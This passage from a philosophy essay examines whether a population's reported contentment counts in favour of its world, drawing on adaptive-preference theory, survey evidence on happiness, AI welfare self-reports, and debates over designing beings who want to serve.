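The philosopher H. E. Baber denies that Nussbaum's examples support the first premise. A woman who accepts a low wage because the alternative is no wage shows only that she prefers little money to none, and she would presumably take a fair wage if somebody offered it. On Baber's reading, people like Jayamma are badly off because they are not living the lives they would choose if they had other options and knew about them, and a preference theory of welfare easily explains this.

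*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey 2010) strengthens Baber's reply by distinguishing several ways in which hardship can change the role of desire in a person's life. One of them is resignation. Someone who has learned that nothing she does improves her situation may stop acting on her desires, or may come to think that her happiness gives nobody a reason to act. She may look content to an outsider, but she still has unsatisfied desires, so she is not an example of a satisfied person who is badly off.

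Khader herself warns that observers can see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may mistake a lack of options for a fact about someone's psychology, overlook a sensible trade-off between goods, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. Robeyns thinks adaptive preferences are real but that scholars should be slow to diagnose them. She quotes David Clark's view that the available evidence in development studies gives only limited support for the phenomenon.

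Baber is probably right about many of the real cases, but this doesn't defeat the argument. The first premise is true if even a few people would turn down an offer of something better while fully aware of what it is. World C has a whole population of such people, who know what world H is like and still prefer their own. Baber also replies that people who acquire a taste for bad conditions are typically better off having it satisfied than frustrated. This is plausible, but an opponent can accept it and still hold that these people would have been better off with different tastes and a different life.

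### Who decides which conditions are bad

The first premise also assumes that an observer can tell which conditions are bad. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, challenges that assumption for disability. Many people with physical disabilities say that they are content with their bodies and would not want to change them. Non-disabled people often respond that these people must have adapted. Barnes objects to dismissing the testimony as adaptation, because doing so presupposes that disability is bad for a person, which is the question the testimony bears on.

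Without the presupposition, the category is far too broad. Most people have come to terms with their sex, their height and their native language, none of which they chose. If a preference were suspect whenever someone formed it by adjusting to a fixed feature of her life, nearly everyone's contentment would be suspect.

Jessica Begon thinks this debate confuses two ways in which a preference can be unreliable. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she calls a preference that misleads about the person's own interests a "well-being" adaptive preference, and one that misleads about what society owes the person a "justice" adaptive preference. She holds that only the well-being kind is irrational. A wheelchair user, for example, may judge correctly that she lives well without walking, but a city council would still be wrong to conclude from her contentment that it can leave the library without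 a ramp.

Her distinction limits what critics of a contented population can claim. They may be able to show that its members have a right to more than they ask for, but it does not follow that their lives are going badly, which an opponent of step 2 has to establish.

### Whether the origin of a preference matters

Even if some people prefer bad conditions because they have adapted to them, the third premise may be false. Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that it is unwise to want what one is unlikely to get. Such wants cause anxiety beforehand and disappointment when they go unmet. They also compete with wants the person could fulfil, and some are uncomfortable in themselves, like an itch. A person who gives them up is usually happier. Breakey notes that even Nussbaum regards giving up the childhood wish to fly as an adaptive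 preference that people are better for having.

Breakey thinks that Elster draws the line between adaptation and character planning too sharply. Few people follow a Stoic regimen, but many burn the photographs of a former lover or tell themselves to grow up. They are shaping their own wants to some extent, and Breakey sees no reason to conclude that they lack autonomy entirely. He adds that a preference can matter even when its origin is plainly bad. In his example, Amy's parents force her to practise tennis as a child because they hope to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game, so taking tennis away from her would harm her.

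The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues from such cases that what matters is whether a person could autonomously keep a preference, however she acquired it. On his test, which Breakey quotes, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Amy would endorse hers, but a man who has talked himself into despising a job he secretly still wants might not endorse his.

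Bruckner acknowledges that not all reflection is adequate, because people can reflectively endorse plainly irrational preferences. But requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Reflection is also a problematic test for people whose whole outlook has adapted. When Jayamma reflects on her wage, she relies on a sense of what women can expect, which she acquired in the same circumstances as her preference. If adaptation has shaped her standards as well as her wants, her endorsement gives the preference little additional support.

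Dale Dorsey goes further than Bruckner and argues that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference to how much it should count. Cases in which two people have the same preference but different histories make this persuasive. One man comes to prefer a life of constant hunger because there has never been enough food, and another comes to prefer it on a whim, though he has plenty to eat. If hunger is bad for the first man despite his preference, it is surely bad for the second. One woman prefers life in a quiet village after living in six cities, and another prefers it because she has never been able to leave. If village life is good for the first woman, it is hard to see why the second woman's history should make it bad for her.

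These pairs support Dorsey if satisfaction is taken to constitute welfare, but not if it is only evidence of welfare. Someone who wants to know whether the village is a good place to live should still give more weight to the satisfaction of the woman who has lived elsewhere, because the other woman might have been equally content in any village.

An opponent of step 2 can therefore use the cases of deprivation in two ways. She can argue, as Baber does, that deprived people still have unsatisfied wants, but step 2 applies only to people who are satisfied. Or she can argue that hunger, ignorance and subordination are bad for people whatever they want. That is a claim about flourishing, and if it is true, it counts against step 2 even where nobody's preferences have adapted.

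### People who never wanted anything else

Unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, the inhabitants of Zwarthoed's treeless world never wanted trees. Elster discusses how preferences form as well as how they change, so he does not insist that a person must once have wanted something different. But his explanation requires a frustration that adaptation relieves or prevents. It can cover a girl from a poor family who never wished to go to university but would have if she had thought it possible. It does not apply to someone who would not have wanted to go under any circumstances, because she has no tension for adaptation to reduce.

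World C's people may be like this, and Elster's tests do little to show a fault in their contentment. If they are free to move to H and choose to stay in C, a lack of alternatives does not explain their preference. Sending some of them to H for several years would test whether the preference is reversible. If they came to prefer H while there and C again after returning, living in each world would be making them prefer it, as with the labourer. If they preferred C throughout, Elster's test would show no sign of adaptation.

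Elster's condition on rankings fails to apply for another reason. H's people strictly prefer H to C, and C's people strictly prefer C to H. Elster rules out such a reversal in a single person, but here two populations disagree. If parents or makers instilled C's preferences on purpose, Elster would condemn this as manipulation, which is a separate objection from adaptation.

Khader's definition does cover people who were content from birth, because none of her three conditions mentions an earlier want. C's people might never have existed under better conditions, so one cannot ask what they themselves would have preferred there. Her third condition avoids this problem because it concerns what a person would have preferred, without requiring it to be the same person.

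The result depends on what C is like. If its people are chronically malnourished, die at forty and do not mind, all three of Khader's conditions are met, and their contentment is no defence of their world. If they are instead healthy, well educated and rich in friends, but find forests dull, their preference conflicts with basic flourishing only if basic flourishing includes contact with living nature. Zwarthoed thinks this is possible but has only modest evidence for it. Nussbaum's list goes beyond the basics and includes being able to live with concern for animals, plants and the world of nature, so she could object to Barry's plastic trees where Khader might not.

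| Account | What makes a preference suspect | People content from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | An unconscious retreat from frustration | No fault, if they would never have wanted anything else |
| Bruckner | The person would not endorse it on reflection | No fault, if they would endorse it |
| Baber | Nothing in its being adaptive; people are badly off when they cannot get what they would prefer | No fault, if they would refuse the alternative |
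| Nussbaum | It leads people to forgo a central capability because of injustice, ignorance or habit | Their world is at fault if it denies them any capability on the list |
| Khader | Conflict with basic flourishing, in someone who grew up in bad conditions | Fault, if they lack the basics and better conditions would have led a person to want them |

The accounts based on flourishing face a further problem if C's people are beings of a new kind. Breakey suggests that objective human goods must be connected with human capacities, which is why nobody counts the inability to fly as a deprivation. By the same reasoning, a being with no capacity for friendship would lack nothing by having no friends. Whoever designs a population could then meet the standard by creating beings with fewer capacities. Criticising that choice requires a standard that applies across kinds, so that a life without friendship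 is poorer whoever lives it. Such a standard is harder to defend than a list of basic human needs.

The limits of human adaptability help somewhat in listing what humans need. Breakey observes that people who are powerless in most areas of life tend to become helpless and unhappy instead of adapting, and he takes this as a hint that everyone needs some control over their own life. This way of identifying needs would not work for a population that had been content with its circumstances from the beginning.

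## What reports of contentment show

Step 1 of the argument, that the population is satisfied, is true by stipulation in the example of worlds H and C, but with a real population somebody has to ask people whether they are satisfied. People who feel good may say they are content, but so may people who expect little or who think it improper to complain to a stranger.

How much a report of contentment shows depends on how likely discontented people are to give it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is content, and that contented people say they are content 90% of the time and discontented people say so 30% of the time. If the person says she is content, the observer should raise the estimate to 75%. If discontented people also say so 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 50%, because she was equally likely to say so whether or not she was content.

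### Health and complaint in India

Sen's case for distrusting the contentment of deprived people draws on a health survey conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, 1949). In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen pointed out that 48.5% of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. When he left out the people who called themselves ill, 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows called their health indifferent. Sen found it hard to believe that the widows were healthier, because widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal. He thought they had come to accept poor health as normal.

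Showing that the widows underreported illness requires evidence about their health that does not come from them. Sen later found such evidence for whole Indian states, as *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) recounts. People in Kerala live longest and are the most literate, yet they report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where schools and medical services are poor, report the least. Americans report even more than Keralans for the same diseases. Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and doctors learn to recognise treatable conditions that others take to be a natural part of life.

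Surveys of individuals complicate this explanation. If schooling makes people notice illness, educated Indians should report more of it than uneducated ones. In 2009, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues tested this with national surveys from the 1990s and 2004 and found the reverse. People with no formal education were about two and a half times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report sickness in the previous 15 days. Srinivasan and his co-authors found a pattern in the same direction in 2014 data. Within Kerala, however, people in the highest-spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest, according to an analysis of 1995–96 data. Easier access to health care may account for some of that difference.

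Poor people may be ill more often, and this may usually outweigh their tendency to notice illness less. Comparing Kerala with Bihar by reported illness would still be misleading, because whole states can differ more in awareness of illness than in health. Bihar would appear to be the healthier state.

The definition of illness also affects how far others can check the answers. In the early rounds of India's National Sample Survey, people counted as ill if they had to stay in bed or could not carry on their normal activities, which a neighbour could have observed. Later rounds counted any departure from physical or mental well-being, so people were ill if they felt ill. A question about contentment is necessarily closer to the later definition.

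### Satisfaction on the streets of Calcutta

For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 of Calcutta's poorest people, who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, the respondents rated their lives as a whole slightly negatively but particular parts of their lives positively. They were less satisfied than more affluent comparison groups but more satisfied than one might expect, and the psychologists suggested that close relationships were part of the reason.

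The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) quotes figures for this study from the popular book *Authentic Happiness*. On a scale from 1 to 3, the respondents rated their lives at 1.93, compared with 2.43 for students at Calcutta University. They rated their families at 2.50 and their food at 2.55. Even income, the part of life they rated lowest, got 2.12, higher than life as a whole. Whether they count as satisfied therefore depends on which question they are asked, and quoting only their answers about food and family would make them seem more satisfied than their overall rating does.

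A second study, Biswas-Diener and Diener's *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* (2006), compared 67 pavement dwellers in Calcutta with 78 homeless people in Fresno, California, and 41 residents of Dignity Village, a self-governing tent camp in Portland, Oregon. All three groups completed a five-item life satisfaction questionnaire, and those who could not read marked their answers on segmented rectangles. Average satisfaction was positive in Calcutta and slightly negative in both American groups.

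The people in Fresno could get free meals, blankets and dental care, so material conditions do not explain their lower satisfaction. The vast majority had a history of sexual or physical abuse, and they often complained that they could not trust the people around them. Many of the pavement dwellers in Calcutta lived with their families, so their relationships may really have been better. But the Americans may also have had a higher standard for a satisfactory life, since they lived among much richer people, and we cannot distinguish these explanations using the averages. The procedures also differed. Biswas-Diener interviewed the Americans himself, while in Calcutta a research assistant found respondents by word of mouth and twelve people refused, some because they worried about what would happen to the results.

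In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, an article for an Indian magazine, Biswas-Diener drew on his interviews to reject both romantic ideas about the noble poor and the idea that money alone can buy happiness.

### Before and after a disability

A survey taken at one time cannot show how satisfied its respondents would have been in other circumstances. Disability offers better evidence, because many people become disabled as adults, and some of them were already taking part in a survey, so their answers from before and after can be compared.

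Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. One explanation is that outsiders are wrong about life with a disability, as Barnes's argument would allow. Another is that people who become disabled lose something and then adapt.

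Researchers can test the second explanation with panel surveys, which question the same people year after year. One nationally representative panel of 39,987 people included 679 who became disabled, and followed them for an average of about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. Another panel, of 27,406 people, included 272 who became disabled, and followed them for an average of about three and a half years before and five years after. Disability was associated with a moderate to large drop in reported happiness, between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, and respondents recovered little of it over the following years.

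Other researchers have found more adaptation. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) estimated that people eventually recover roughly 30% to 50% of the well-being they lose after becoming disabled, depending on the severity of the disability, though they called their calculations illustrative. Poole (2022), in a doctoral thesis on British adults of working age, found that severity was the main determinant of how much well-being changed. A severe but short-term disability was associated with a fall of about half a point on a seven-point scale in its first year.

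The panels and the interviews are compatible, because a person whose satisfaction falls from 8 to 7 has lost something but may still describe her life as good. Albrecht and Devlieger asked people how good their lives were, while the panels measured changes in satisfaction. Neither result shows that the impairment itself caused the loss, which might have come from losing a job or living in a town without ramps.

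The persistent drop is still evidence that people's answers do not always adjust to whatever happens to them, so reports of contentment are informative about at least one kind of lasting change. They are less informative for people disabled since birth, or for world C's people, because neither group has earlier answers to compare with their current ones.

### Nineteen small societies

International surveys usually find that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with a national income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5 on the Cantril ladder, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) looked at communities that such surveys often miss. Their local partners interviewed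 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, many of them Indigenous people who live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging.

The respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The average across the sites was 6.8, although the researchers estimated that annual income was below $1,000 per person at most sites. Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala averaged 8.6, and three other sites, in Brazil, Paraguay and Chile, averaged above 8. The lowest average was 5.1, among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe.

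Part of the contrast with the national figures comes from the wording of the question. Galbraith's team asked how satisfied people were with their lives, while the Gallup World Poll uses the Cantril ladder, whose top step is the best possible life. Where researchers have asked both questions in the same countries, the satisfaction question has produced higher answers, by an average of one point in the most recent comparison. The gap tends to be larger where incomes are low, perhaps because the word "best" leads poor people to think of the rich. Subtracting one point would still leave the Guatemalan farmers at 7.6, above nearly every country in the Gallup data.

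Galbraith and colleagues also checked whether the interview method affected the answers. Average satisfaction was 6.7 at the six sites where interviewers used a line instead of numbers for some or all respondents, and 6.8 elsewhere. It was 5.8 at the four sites where interviewers gave examples of satisfying or unsatisfying experiences, and 7.1 elsewhere. The second difference is not statistically significant, but with only four sites in one group, a test could easily miss a real effect.

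The spread of answers also varied widely. In Kumbungu, Ghana, the answers of 174 people had a standard deviation of only 0.5, so most of them chose nearly the same number. In Vavatenina, Madagascar, the standard deviation among 39 people was 3.7. Lives in Kumbungu may really be that similar, or people there may regard a middling number as the proper answer, whatever kind of year they have had.

The high averages probably reflect something real about these communities. Which village people lived in explained far more of the variation in satisfaction than their individual wealth did, and earlier research links satisfaction to family, trust and time in nature, none of which requires much money. But people may also be following local customs about how to answer. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies where average satisfaction was slightly above neutral, found that respondents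 often gave no detailed reason for their answers, especially when they were satisfied. It also warns that culture shapes how people express happiness. The results from small societies are therefore good evidence that people can be content with little money, but weaker evidence that a village averaging 8.6 feels better than a country averaging 7.

### The same number on two scales

Two populations can give the same answer on a 0-to-10 scale even if one feels much better than the other. Suppose felt welfare could be measured in units that are the same for everyone, with 0 as the worst life anyone has. If each population sets 10 at the best life it can picture and spaces the other numbers evenly below it, a person's answer is her felt welfare divided by that of the best life she can picture, times 10.

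| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Felt welfare | 70 | 35 |
| Best life its members can picture | 100 | 50 |
| Answer to the survey | 7 | 7 |
| Rating of a described life worth 40 units | 4 | 8 |

B's people feel half as good as A's people, but both groups answer 7, and neither is lying or confused. If B's people learn of better lives, so that the best one they can picture rises from 50 to 70, their answers fall from 7 to 5 even though they feel the same as before. If instead their felt welfare rises to 42 while the best life they can picture rises to 60, they still answer 7 and appear to have gained nothing.

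Learning about better lives can lower a person's reported satisfaction in two ways that are easy to confuse. A woman who sees how her rich cousins live may feel worse, in which case her lower answer is accurate. If she feels the same but chooses a lower number, her use of the scale has changed.

Researchers have tried to correct for such differences by asking everyone to rate the same thing. In the last row of the table, both populations read a description of a life worth 40 units, and A's people rate it 4 while B's people rate it 8. B's ratings are twice as high as A's for the same life, so B's 7 corresponds to 3.5 on A's scale. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), using questions that should have the same correct answer for everyone. Among about 3,350 people recruited online, they found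 substantial differences in how people used the scales, and correcting for them sometimes changed the results of standard analyses.

A more recent approach uses people's memories to correct for the possibility that they reinterpret the rating scale as their society changes. A man might have given his life a 7 ten years ago and give it a 7 today, but now rate his life ten years ago as a 5. By his present scale his life has improved by two points, though his answers at the time show no change. In *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2025), the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik corrected old American surveys in this way and found that well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, while the uncorrected answers were roughly flat. However, the correction depends on memory, and people may underrate their past because they like to think they have made progress.

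Both methods are harder to use when two populations have different values. Suppose H's people rate a life without forests 3 and C's people rate it 9. A researcher who assumed that everyone sees the described life the same way would attribute the whole difference to how the two populations use the scale. But C's people might enjoy such a life more, or care about different things. A description can calibrate a scale only if both populations agree about how good the described life would be, and H and C disagree about that.

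### Reports from AI systems

Reports of contentment from AI systems are the hardest to interpret. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, first learns to predict text that people wrote, including many descriptions of human feelings. Its developer then trains it to answer in a certain way. Both stages affect what the model writes when someone asks whether it is content.

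In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model choices between tasks, it usually avoided harmful ones. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, interviewed the model about its consciousness, welfare and public release. The model usually said it was very uncertain whether it had any experiences, but it was willing to speculate that any welfare it had was mostly positive.

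Eleos did not take these answers at face value. Its interviewers found that the model was extremely suggestible and described itself differently depending on how they framed the conversation. They also saw no strong evidence that such models can reliably observe their own internal states. The answers could come from imitating human writing, or from the developer's decisions about how the model should talk about itself. Eleos still thought the interviews were worth doing, partly to establish a practice of asking models such questions.

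Even consistent answers may reflect a model's training rather than its actual state. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the model put the probability that it was conscious at 15% to 20% under a variety of prompts. The model might answer this consistently because it had examined itself, or because its training had taught it to express moderate uncertainty. Its choices are open to the same doubt. Anthropic trains its models to avoid causing harm, so a model's avoidance of harmful tasks may show only that the training worked.

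One way to test a model's reports about itself is to change something inside the model and see whether the reports change too. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns of internal activity that represent particular concepts and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time, so its reports had some connection to its internal states but were unreliable. Noticing a concept is also very different from being content, and nobody knows which internal state, if any, would count as contentment in a model.

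The calculation at the start of this section applies especially to language models. If a developer trains a model to say 95% of the time that it is content, whatever its condition, hearing it say so should not change an observer's confidence that it is. The training makes the report uninformative, but doesn't show that the model is discontented or feels nothing. Human customs about cheerfulness can have a similar effect, but when a villager always says that life is good, interviewers can also observe her face and body and talk to neighbours who know her. An observer of a language model has fewer independent signs to compare with its words, and there is less agreement about what those signs mean. Whether real contentment would be worth having if somebody designed it into a population is a separate question.

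### Comparisons over time

Reports of contentment are better suited to tracking changes within one population than to comparing two populations. Suppose a population's average answer equals a + b × felt welfare, where a reflects its general tendency to give high or low numbers and b, which is positive, reflects how far its answers move when felt welfare changes. If a and b stay the same, a fall in the answers means felt welfare has fallen, even if nobody knows their values. To compare the felt welfare of two populations, a researcher has to know a and b for each.

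The panels on disability make the easier comparison, between each person's answers before and after the disability. The result would be misleading only if people had also begun to use the scale differently. Prati and Senik's work suggests that this can happen. It is most likely over long periods or after large changes in people's lives. A drop within a year or two, confirmed by worse sleep or more days off work, is much harder to attribute to differences in how people use the scale than a gap between Guatemala and Denmark.

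The people of world H rate their world 8 and the people of world C rate theirs 9, but these ratings therefore do not show that C's people feel better, or even as good. But if C's rating fell from 9 to 6 after its rulers closed the theatres, that would be good evidence that its people had lost something they valued. Comparing ratings before and after a change works less well for artificial minds that their makers retrain, because the training that changed a model's condition could also change how it answers the question.

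## Contentment produced by upbringing or design

Parents, teachers or makers set out to make C's people content. Even if those people are as content as they say, a critic may say that approval obtained this way should not count in C's favour. Elster's account of adaptation does not settle whether the critic is right, because he treated manipulation as separate from adaptation.

### Acceptance that power has produced

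The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) addressed a similar problem in politics with his "critical theory principle", under which people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if that same power produced the acceptance. The principle, proposed in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, is named after the tradition of social criticism that tries to free people from beliefs that help keep them down.

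Suppose a mill owner pays for the only school in a valley. The teachers tell the children that his family is wiser than theirs and ought to run the valley, and the children grow up believing it. The owner cannot then cite their agreement as a reason he should rule, because his rule produced it. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who edited Williams's book, points out that for the principle to work from inside a society, we have to hope that people like these can see for themselves how they came to believe what they were taught.

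The principle removes one defence of the owner's rule, but it does not show that he rules badly or that the villagers are badly off. It mainly concerns the authority role of satisfaction.

To apply the principle to world C, we need to know whose power the contentment is supposed to justify. If C's makers still govern C and point to its people's contentment, the case is like the valley. If the makers are long dead and nobody in C has power over anyone else, there is no power for the contentment to justify. The principle might still apply to what the makers did. In Zwarthoed's example, a generation that destroys living nature while teaching its children not to want it has power over those children, and it cannot excuse the destruction by saying that the children don't mind.

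Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from political life itself. On Aytac's reading, the principle tests how people came to accept something, which is separate from whether anyone dominates them. This may be a problem for Williams's politics, but it helps a critic of C, who can question the source of the contentment even if nobody in C is oppressed.

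In his 1981 study of critical theory, the philosopher Raymond Geuss discussed a related test, which is whether people would keep a belief if they knew how they had come to hold it. If the villagers stopped believing in the owner's wisdom after learning who paid their teachers and why, their earlier agreement was worth little.

In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey attributes to Williams the different question of whether the ruled would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. The two questions can have different answers in the valley. A villager might never have come to admire the owner without the school, but might still admire him after learning about the payments because she has since watched him manage two floods well.

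Thoroughly trained people can easily pass Geuss's test. In *Brave New World*, Lenina is glad that she is not an Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste. Her companion Henry replies that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as glad not to be a Beta or an Alpha. Both know how such attitudes arise, yet neither gives up their own. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence for a belief than failing it is against one.

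### What every upbringing does

The main objection to all these tests is that every upbringing leads people to endorse something. H's people also learned what to value from parents and teachers, and they give H an 8. If an attitude loses its authority because it was taught, their 8 has no more authority than the 9 C's people give C.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, sees the same danger for any theory on which a person's history can undermine her autonomy, or self-government. Unless the theory distinguishes manipulation from ordinary influence, it implies either that hypnosis is compatible with autonomy or that no human being has ever been autonomous.

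Williams's principle is narrower than the objection suggests, because it applies only where the power in question is the sole reason people accept something. A pupil may first believe that 91 is not a prime number because her teacher says so, but once she multiplies 7 by 13 she no longer depends on the teacher. Values are harder to check. A child whose parents raised her to love chamber music can test her taste only by listening, with an ear that her upbringing trained. Anyone who wants to discount C's approval but keep H's must therefore find a difference between the two upbringings.

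### Where the upbringings might differ

Coercion is the most obvious reason to discount contentment of this kind, but it could count against C's schools without counting against its laboratories. If C's teachers beat any child who admired a forest, C's approval of plastic trees looks worthless, and the nurses who give Huxley's babies electric shocks are guilty of something similar. In both cases someone overrides a will that already exists. A maker who builds a mind that likes plastic trees from its first moment overrides nobody's wishes.

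Concealment is also a reason for doubt. The owner's scheme depends on the villagers not knowing who pays for the school, and people who hide their methods often have reason to expect objections if they are found out. The description of World C specifies that its people know what both worlds are like, but not whether they know how their own tastes arose. If their makers hid this, the people's approval is suspect until they find out and reconsider. If the makers published everything, their openness is less reassuring than it seems, as Henry and Lenina's conversation shows.

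Bales seems more concerned with whether the producer benefits. He thinks a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires because they serve her creator, whatever she desires. He does not object to design as such, and doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him. A creator can choose a being's goals with that being's flourishing in mind, and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them.

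Parents often have mixed motives. A farmer may teach his daughter to love the farm partly because he needs help with the harvest, and she may still love it for good reasons. But his interest affects how much an observer can learn from her contentment. If C's makers saved money by leaving out the forests, they had a reason to make people like C however poor a place it was, so the people's approval is weak evidence that C is good. It would be better evidence if the makers had nothing to gain from it and had been willing to change C when people disliked it.

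Exposure to alternatives would help distinguish a considered preference from a merely familiar one. C's people know about H, but a description of a forest is a poor substitute for living beside one for a year, and they may have learned about H only after their tastes had set. If C sent its children to live in H for part of their schooling and let them choose afterwards, their approval of C would count for more than if C had only given them an accurate description of H at thirty.

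Bales takes his account of the ability to revise from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In Mele's example, Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is not, until the dean has Beth hypnotised into Ann's psychological twin. Their motives are now similar, but only Ann seems autonomous. Mele would say that the hypnosis compelled Beth. He extends the idea to creation, arguing that a maker compels a being by giving it desires that it is practically unable to shed. Humans may start life with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they also have many others that they can drop or that they develop later.

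On this account, the approval of C's people is suspect if nothing they learned could make them stop liking C. A good test is whether their rating falls when C gets worse. If they still give it a 9 after the water turns foul, their approval probably comes from their training alone. This test is better than checking whether anyone has ever stopped liking C, because people who could stop might all have good reason to stay content.

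This last difference is the most useful of the five for deciding how much C's approval shows. It applies to both schooling and design, and it can be used without first deciding whether forests matter. But it cannot show that the approval is correct, because people who would object to foul water might still be unable to see anything wrong with a world without trees.

### The case for willing servants

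The differences are hardest to apply when makers create beings to want a particular role. Philosophers have discussed such cases mainly in relation to artificial minds. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building non-human persons designed to want to do tasks that humans find unpleasant. He grants that slavery is wrong, and that it is wrong to alter an existing person to make him want to serve. But the persons he defends building would have the desire from the moment they exist, and he argues that they are not slaves because nobody makes them work against their will.

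Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, develops the defence with an imaginary Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes a person to order, out of flesh or metal, at the push of a button. One button produces a person much like anyone else, and Petersen finds pressing it no worse than fertility treatment. Another produces someone with an unusually strong love of mathematics or sculpture, which parents already try to cultivate. A third produces a person whose greatest pleasure is the happiness of others. The last buttons produce people who delight in looking after two particular children, in well-run sewers, or in clean, folded laundry. At each step, Petersen asks why pressing this button would be wrong if pressing the previous one was not.

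Petersen relies heavily on an argument from duplicates. Over millions of years, natural selection might produce humans with an inborn passion for helping others, and it would be odd to call them unfree or to blame their parents for having them. The machine could produce an exact molecular copy of one of them today. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the copy would be less free than the original only because it came into existence differently. Humans did not choose the liking for sugar or the disgust at the smell of sewage that they got from evolution, and he sees no reason why desires that come from a designer should be less a person's own.

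Petersen gives similar replies to more specific objections. The laundry lover is a means to other people's ends, but so is a shopkeeper, and Kant objects to treating people merely as means, without respect for their own ends. Her own end is clean laundry. She can also reflect on her desires and perhaps reason herself out of them, as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating. If she did, it would be wrong to make her continue. If people stopped wearing clothes, Petersen thinks we would owe her dirty clothes to wash, even though nobody else needed them cleaned.

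Critics may still call the laundry lover's life poor. John Stuart Mill distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones by what people prefer after experiencing both, but Petersen points out that she might sit through a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer the laundry. Mill's test relies on her own preferences, so whoever designs those preferences also determines the result. Someone who thinks that friendship and understanding are better than laundry for anyone must say so directly, as an objective list theorist would.

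Petersen is not sure he is right. He sometimes feels there is something "ethically fishy" about the buttons, though he puts little weight on the feeling because similar reactions to unfamiliar people have often been wrong. He also warns that anyone able to build such servants would have a strong incentive to find the practice acceptable, and recommends a wide margin of safety.

### Self-respect and borrowed desires

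In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza reject Petersen's conclusion. They start with a talking cow from Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten and introduces itself to restaurant guests as the dish of the day. They suppose that the cow has a humanlike mind and therefore deserves the same moral consideration as a human. In their view, the cow is wrong to value its life less than a meal, and its creators are to blame. They conclude that designers should give any being of human moral standing an appropriate sense of its own worth.

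They also propose that any being able to reflect on its values should have time and opportunity to explore other values and possibly change its own. They illustrate the two requirements with five imaginary beings.

| Being | What it wants | Proper sense of its own worth | Chance to explore other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cow | To become dinner | No | No |
| Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler | Whatever its owner wants | Probably not | No |
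| Disposable Comrade, a robot soldier | To die rather than let a human comrade run even a small risk | Probably not | No |
| Sun Probe | To dive into the Sun on its first mission, for science | Unclear | No |
| Second Probe | The same mission, chosen after a childhood and schooling among other robots | Unclear | Yes |

The two probes challenge Petersen's argument from duplicates to some extent. They may be identical in mind and body apart from their memories, and both die in ecstasy, but Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that Second Probe's choice is more autonomous because it had years to weigh other ways of living. Yet they find Sun Probe the hardest of their cases, and see something beautiful in a being so well suited to its task. They are most confident in their judgement about the cow. It also dies for something trivial, a further fault that education would not remove.

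Bales objects to willing servitude even where nobody dies. He makes the case as favourable to Petersen as he can, supposing that the servants are happy, free to leave, never asked to do anything immoral, and willing from the start. He argues that a servant who wants only to satisfy someone else has no independent desires. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and if the human stopped caring, so would the servant. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain. He thinks that someone who directs all her actions towards another's wishes fails to respond to her own value, and that creating a being to live this way disrespects it.

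This objection is strong against Robo-Jeeves but weaker against Petersen's laundry lover. She wants the laundry clean for its own sake, and would still want it clean if every human stopped caring. As Bales acknowledges, his argument from borrowed desires applies mainly to beings whose goal is service itself. In her case, he has to rely on her makers' motives and on how hard it would be for her to shed the desire. He also assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relations to others, which Petersen denies in his argument from duplicates.

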